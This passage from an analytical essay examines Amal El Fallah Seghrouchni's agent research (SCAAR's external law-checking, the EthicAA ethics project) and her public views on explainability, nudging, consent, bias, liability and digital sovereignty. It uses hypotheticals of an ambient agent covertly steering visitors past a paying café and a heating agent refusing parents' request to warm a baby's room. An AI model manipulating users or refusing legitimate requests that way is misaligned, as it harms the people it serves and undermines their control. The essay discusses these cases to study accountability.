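The driver makes a simple ethical judgement by weighing a rule against the reasons for breaking it. SCAAR's control part makes no such judgement. Chopinaud and colleagues defined laws as norms that agents do not take into account in their decision process, but they also assumed that an agent knows its laws, either because the developer built it to comply or because it has its own representation of them and tries to respect it. A BDI agent could therefore still consider L1 when choosing a plan, but the control part checks the result in the same way whatever the agent's reasons were.

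The control part also treats a law that protects people the same way as one that protects a message queue. A hospital could write an ethical law, such as a ban on giving a drug without a doctor's approval, but the hospital would be doing the ethical thinking. "Ethical" is the wrong word for SCAAR, whose creators described their laws as requirements on the system.

The French project EthicAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents) aimed to build some of the judgement into the agent. *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014) presented the project's aims. Its list of team members does not include El Fallah Seghrouchni, but it does include Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Gauvain Bourgne of LIP6, as well as Catherine Tessier and Olivier Boissier, the two reviewers of Chopinaud's thesis. Some of the team therefore knew SCAAR well, but this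 does not make EthicAA El Fallah Seghrouchni's work or a continuation of it.

The EthicAA team objected to fixed ethical rules for two reasons. First, software often can't tell whether a rule applies. For example, the law of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, which is difficult for a machine because the relevant features depend on context. Second, the team held that none of the many ethical frameworks is better than the others, so a designer who builds one in is choosing an answer to a question that philosophers haven't settled. The team wanted agents that could recognise and manage conflicts between principles, while accepting that some conflicts have no good solution.

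Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, defined the concepts such an agent would need. Moral rules label actions as good or bad in a context, and values such as freedom or benevolence support these rules. Ethical principles reconcile the moral rules with the law and with the agent's desires and abilities. Judgement is the ability to find the most satisfying option given a set of principles. A moral rule labels stealing as bad, for instance, but under an ethical principle it may still be acceptable for a starving orphan to take an apple. The project's report includes a process for making these judgements with BDI agents. Both projects used Petri nets, which this report uses to model the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

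One of the EthicAA team's cases shows how the two designs differ. A medical monitoring system detects that a patient is doing something risky, the patient tells it that he wants privacy, and the system must decide whether to warn the doctor. An EthicAA-style agent might have one moral rule for protecting patients and another against disclosing what they want kept private. A principle that weighs consequences would favour a warning if the danger was serious, while one based on duties might favour silence if the system had promised confidentiality. The agent would have to choose between these answers and be able to justify its choice.

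In SCAAR, the hospital might have one law that obliges the agent to report risky behaviour and another that forbids it to disclose information against the patient's wishes. The agent would break one of them whatever it did. The law language has no way to rank laws, so the expert would have to anticipate the conflict and write an exception into one of them.

That is a limitation, but it has advantages in a hospital. The staff know who decided on the exception, and they can read it, argue about it and change it before any patient is affected. The check does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so a mistake in that reasoning doesn't disable it. SCAAR's design is the better one for a requirement that someone can state precisely and that should have no unforeseen exceptions.

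EthicAA's design is more useful where nobody can list the exceptions in advance, as in the driver's case. However, a version of the team's objection to fixed rules also applies to its agents. An agent that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant cannot apply a moral rule about civilians either, however carefully it reasons. It is also hard to show that such an agent judges well. Belloni and colleagues proposed to measure, among other things, the proportion of known ethical conflicts that the system detects. A good score would be weak evidence that the system can handle conflicts its designers had not thought of, and those conflicts are the main reason for giving an agent judgement.

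*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article for the Fordham Law Review, is about designing AI agents to obey the laws that apply to people. It defines these agents as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and warns that they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. SCAAR's method would be hard to apply to these laws. L1 can be checked because sending a message corresponds to one clause with two arguments, but no clause corresponds to fraud or negligence. A checker would have to interpret what the agent had done and why, which takes some of the judgement that SCAAR kept out of its control part.

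## Her public arguments on ethics, explanation and human control

In SCAAR the customer decided what the agents must not do, and the software only checked that they complied. In interviews and speeches, El Fallah Seghrouchni has addressed the separate question of what people ought to demand of such systems. In the early 2020s she spoke as a professor at Sorbonne University and a member of COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology. She also headed AI Movement, an AI centre attached to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco. On 23 October 2024 she became Morocco's minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform. According to Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), she handed the ministry over to Ahmed Rahhou on 19 October 2026. Statements she made as minister may reveal less about her own views, because a minister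 also has to present her government's policy.

### Ethics in her publications

As of 8 March 2025, the dblp bibliography of her work had 200 entries, including edited volumes and preprints, and none had "ethics" or "explainability" in its title. Her profile at SCAI, Sorbonne's AI centre, lists ethics as one of eleven skills, but the five publications selected there are about patrolling agents and ambient systems.

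Engineers often use other words for concerns about ethics, explanation and human control, so the titles of their papers can mislead. A SCAAR paper from 2006 is called *Prevention of Harmful Behaviors Within Cognitive and Autonomous Agents*, and Aerial, a framework from 2012, supports human decision-making. In 2000 she and Christian Lemaître published a theory of what agents' messages mean, based partly on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action. For Habermas, someone who makes a claim must be ready to give reasons if a listener challenges it. People now ask something similar of AI systems, although the 2000 theory concerned messages between agents.

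*Agent programming in the cognitive era* and *Transcultural Health-Aware Guides for the Elderly*, both from 2020, continued the work on agents. Rafael Bordini is the first author of both, and El Fallah Seghrouchni is one of five authors on the former and six on the latter, so neither could establish her own position on ethics. Much of her other work from these years used machine learning, including co-authored papers on neural networks that detect drones, network intrusions or underwater sounds. She was therefore working with systems that are hard to explain when she spoke publicly about explanation, and this experience may have influenced her views more than the earlier agents did.

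### Explaining what a system did

In *Ethics*, an interview that the telecoms consultancy Sofrecom published on 21 June 2021, she gave three reasons for AI's rapid rise: faster hardware, the mass collection of data, and powerful, almost ready-to-use tools from large technology companies. She said these tools let people without expertise deploy very sophisticated algorithms, some of which reach conclusions in ways too complex for humans to explain. In her account, this "black box" effect gave rise to research on explainability.

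Her concern is partly that non-experts use these tools. An expert who can't explain a prediction may still know when to distrust it, but a shop manager who has just bought the software probably doesn't. One of her safeguards was that everyone should receive regular, transparent, fair and understandable information.

She did not mention her own agents in the interview, so any connection between them and her remarks is an inference from comparing the two. The comparison works fairly well for explanation. If a student asks why a BDI agent sent them to the library before the cafeteria, a programmer can point to the agent's belief that the library closes in twenty minutes and to the plan it chose. A neural network has no single belief like this that a programmer could point to.

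Her later work on machine maintenance also bears on explanation. In 2022, Abdelouadoud Kerarmi, Assia Kamal Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni published an optimised fuzzy-logic model for maintenance, and in 2024 they published a method of deriving fuzzy rules with a decision tree and a truth table. A fuzzy rule is an if-then statement whose terms can be partly true. For example, a rule might be "if the bearing is hot and the vibration is strong, suspect wear", and at 70 degrees "the bearing is hot" might count as 0.6 true. A technician can read this rule and object that this particular machine always runs hot. This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows, because a technician is unlikely to read two thousand of them before a repair.

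Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, an article for the French data protection authority, considered it unavoidable to ask how people can understand and master AI systems, but were sceptical about what more than ten years of research on explanation methods had achieved. Their doubts matter for El Fallah Seghrouchni's position, although they were not replying to her. She did not say in the interview whether people should use a system that no method can explain.

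SCAAR offers a partial answer. Its control part can stop an agent from sending two messages within one second, even if nobody knows why the agent tried to send the second. People can therefore keep some control over a system they don't understand if they can state in advance what it must not do. But this doesn't help someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's system and who wants to know the reason, even if the rejection broke no written rule.

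### Influence and consent

El Fallah Seghrouchni told Sofrecom that AI can be intrusive because it "challenges humans in their most intimate aspects". She said it can argue with users, produce emotions in them and manipulate them through nudges, which encourage a person to make a decision "that they mistakenly believe they have freely chosen".

This definition is harsher than the usual one. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* the interview cites, used "nudge" to mean a change in how options are presented that leaves them all open, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. A diner can notice the fruit and still take the cake. Her description fits cases where the influence works only because the person is unaware of it, which are the cases that most need a safeguard.

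Ambient intelligence is well suited to this kind of influence because its designers want it to be unobtrusive. In Ao Dai, the Navigator agent calculates a visitor's path between offices. If a café paid the building's owner, the agent could send visitors on a longer route past the café. They would still reach their meetings and have no reason to suspect anything. Olaru's agent that holds back a colleague's message until after a deadline also controls what its user sees, although for the user's benefit. The research concentrated on making such help relevant, while in the interview she was concerned with whether people know that something is influencing them. Making people aware of the influence sometimes conflicts with keeping the system unobtrusive.

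She praised a draft amendment to Chile's constitution, presented in October 2020, that would protect mental identity from manipulation. In 2024 she, Youssef Hmamouche and two other colleagues released a preprint on a language model that decodes spoken text from brain recordings made without surgery. Such a decoder could help people who have lost their speech, but it could also reveal words that someone had not chosen to share, so her argument about protecting the mind would apply to it.

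Her main remedy was consent. She wanted technologies to suit the "technological IQ" of their users, so that people could give free and informed consent, and she wanted a public debate about the technical and social stakes. She also wanted users to be able to withdraw their consent and have their data corrected or erased. These are rights under the GDPR, the European data protection law, which she mentioned in the same interview. She is more likely to have taken them from that law than from her research, although the Campus framework did ask users to confirm or correct its guesses about them.

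Informed consent is hardest to get from some of the people AI might help most. El Fallah Seghrouchni named robots that accompany cognitively impaired people as one of AI's attractions. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to understand what such a robot records, however well its makers adapt the explanation. A relative or guardian would have to decide for them, and her list of safeguards has no rule for such decisions.

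### Privacy, bias and trust

In discussing privacy, she cited the work of Alan Westin, whose definition of privacy Piette's team had used in their papers on smart homes. This suggests some continuity with the earlier research, but the evidence is modest because many people who write about privacy cite Westin.

She also wanted data collection to be proportionate, with legal limits on how long anyone may use the data. The deployment system left these matters to application developers. A time limit would protect people like the courier in the video doorkeeper example, who never agreed to appear on a neighbour's television. Limits on collection and storage are more useful to them than a right to withdraw consent they never gave.

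She also called for the eradication of every kind of bias, including cognitive, economic and selection bias. Her agent research contributed little to this argument, because the group's programmers mostly wrote the agents' rules by hand, while much of the current concern is about systems that learn from data. Eradication is too much to expect. A company that trains a recruitment program on its past decisions can correct selection bias by adding more applications from women, but if its managers used to reject qualified women, the program will still learn from those rejections. To find the problem, the company has to know which applicants are women, and for other biases it may need to know their ethnicity or health. Proportionate data collection would have to allow for such checks, and she did not discuss how to balance limits on data collection with the need to detect bias.

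She acknowledged a tension between efficiency and ethics, but answered that "we must not open Pandora's box under the pretext of accelerating innovation" and that the real question is what kind of society people want. She also argued that ethics would create the confidence needed for AI to help with technical progress, health crises and the development of emerging countries.

Chopinaud's work on SCAAR had also started from trust, specifically the trust of industrial customers. El Fallah Seghrouchni applied a similar concern to whole societies, but relied on rights and public debate rather than Petri nets. Trust is a poor measure of whether a system is ethical, however. By her own account of nudges, people may feel free while being manipulated, and they may well trust the system manipulating them. Her argument would be stronger if it rested on what the system does to people and treated trust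 as a welcome result.

### UNESCO and the ethics of connected objects

Her work at COMEST came closest to the subject of her research. In the interview she said that she and 17 other experts were studying the ethics of connected objects, among other topics. Ambient intelligence uses connected objects, so she had an unusual amount of relevant experience. In September 2021 the commission adopted UNESCO's *The ethical implications of the Internet of Things (IoT)*. The commission is the report's only named author, so no particular argument in it can be attributed to her.

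In the same year, all 193 member states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. In her interview, she had described the draft as under discussion and cited it, along with work by the OECD and the European Parliament, as evidence of global awareness. She did not claim to have written any of these texts. Her appeals to dignity, human rights and non-discrimination resemble the language of such bodies much more than the language of her papers on agents.

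She also discussed connected objects in the interview, but mostly as an engineer. She said that, combined with 5G, they would have to make autonomous decisions in changing surroundings, and she mentioned smart buildings, autonomous cars and remote surgery. She did not address who should be able to stop them. Most of her safeguards concern what organisations may do with people's data and what they must tell those people. None requires that a person be able to override a machine while it is acting, which is surprising given that she had helped to build SCAAR.

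Human control is especially important for weapons, and her later research on detecting and tracking drones has obvious military uses. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which has published a profile of her, ran the secretariat of a Dutch-initiated global commission on military AI. The commission ended its work in September 2025 with a report on responsible military AI. HCSS mentions no role for her in its account of the commission, so the report is not evidence of her views on autonomous weapons.

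### Responsibility for autonomous agents

In Geneva on 7 July 2026, she called for a new model of accountability for agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. According to Maroc.ma's *المغرب يدعو إلى إرساء نموذج جديد لمساءلة أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيلة*, she considered liability for these systems probably one of the decade's biggest legal challenges. The day before, she had attended the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting in Geneva with representatives of more than 170 countries, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026) reported.

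Her group defines an autonomous agent as one that can refuse a request, which shows why responsibility for harm can be difficult to assign. Suppose a heating agent refuses the parents' request to warm their baby's bedroom, and the baby falls ill. The parents asked for the right thing, the programmer may never have imagined a baby in that room, and the manufacturer can say that the agent followed its priorities.

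Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents are involved. If ten A agents together overload a B agent without breaking SCAAR's limit on messages, the customer who set the limit, the developer and whoever decided to run ten agents have all contributed to the failure. If the agents belonged to ten different companies, each company could truthfully say that its agent had behaved correctly.

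A legislator could make whoever deploys an agent pay for the damage regardless of fault. This is simple for the victim, but a small business might then be liable for a defect in software it cannot inspect. Making the developer pay would encourage safer design, although the developer doesn't control how customers use the agent. Either rule would settle the heating case more easily than the case of the ten companies, where a court would still have to divide the damage between them. Records of each agent's actions would help. SCAAR's checkpoints already report an agent's actions to its control part, and a similar mechanism could keep a log for investigators.

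Of her public arguments, this one is the most likely to have come partly from her agent research. She had worked for decades on programs that make their own decisions, and her group had treated unplanned joint behaviour as a practical problem since at least 2005. But the argument may also have other sources. She had already cited a European Parliament resolution on liability for AI in 2021, and in Geneva she was speaking for a government. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that her ministry linked Morocco's participation in the dialogue to two national programmes, "AI Made in Morocco" and "Maroc Digital 2030", and to the aim of sovereign, responsible and inclusive AI that creates value.

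### Digital sovereignty

Hespress reported that when she left the ministry, she listed a national AI roadmap among its achievements. The roadmap aimed to take Morocco from consuming technology to being able to produce and develop it, in order to protect the country's digital sovereignty. In Geneva she had discussed technological sovereignty with the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, and both supported partnerships that transfer skills and strengthen local capacities.

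This resembles Piette's complaint about household devices that send everything to an outside server. In both cases, people depend on a distant company and have little say in what it does. But Piette's system let each device's owner decide, whereas digital sovereignty lets the state or domestic companies decide. Keeping a Moroccan patient's records on a server in Rabat may make them safer from a foreign company, but it does not stop a Moroccan official from reading them without good reason. The limits on collection and the right to erasure that she proposed in 2021 would have to apply to government servers too.
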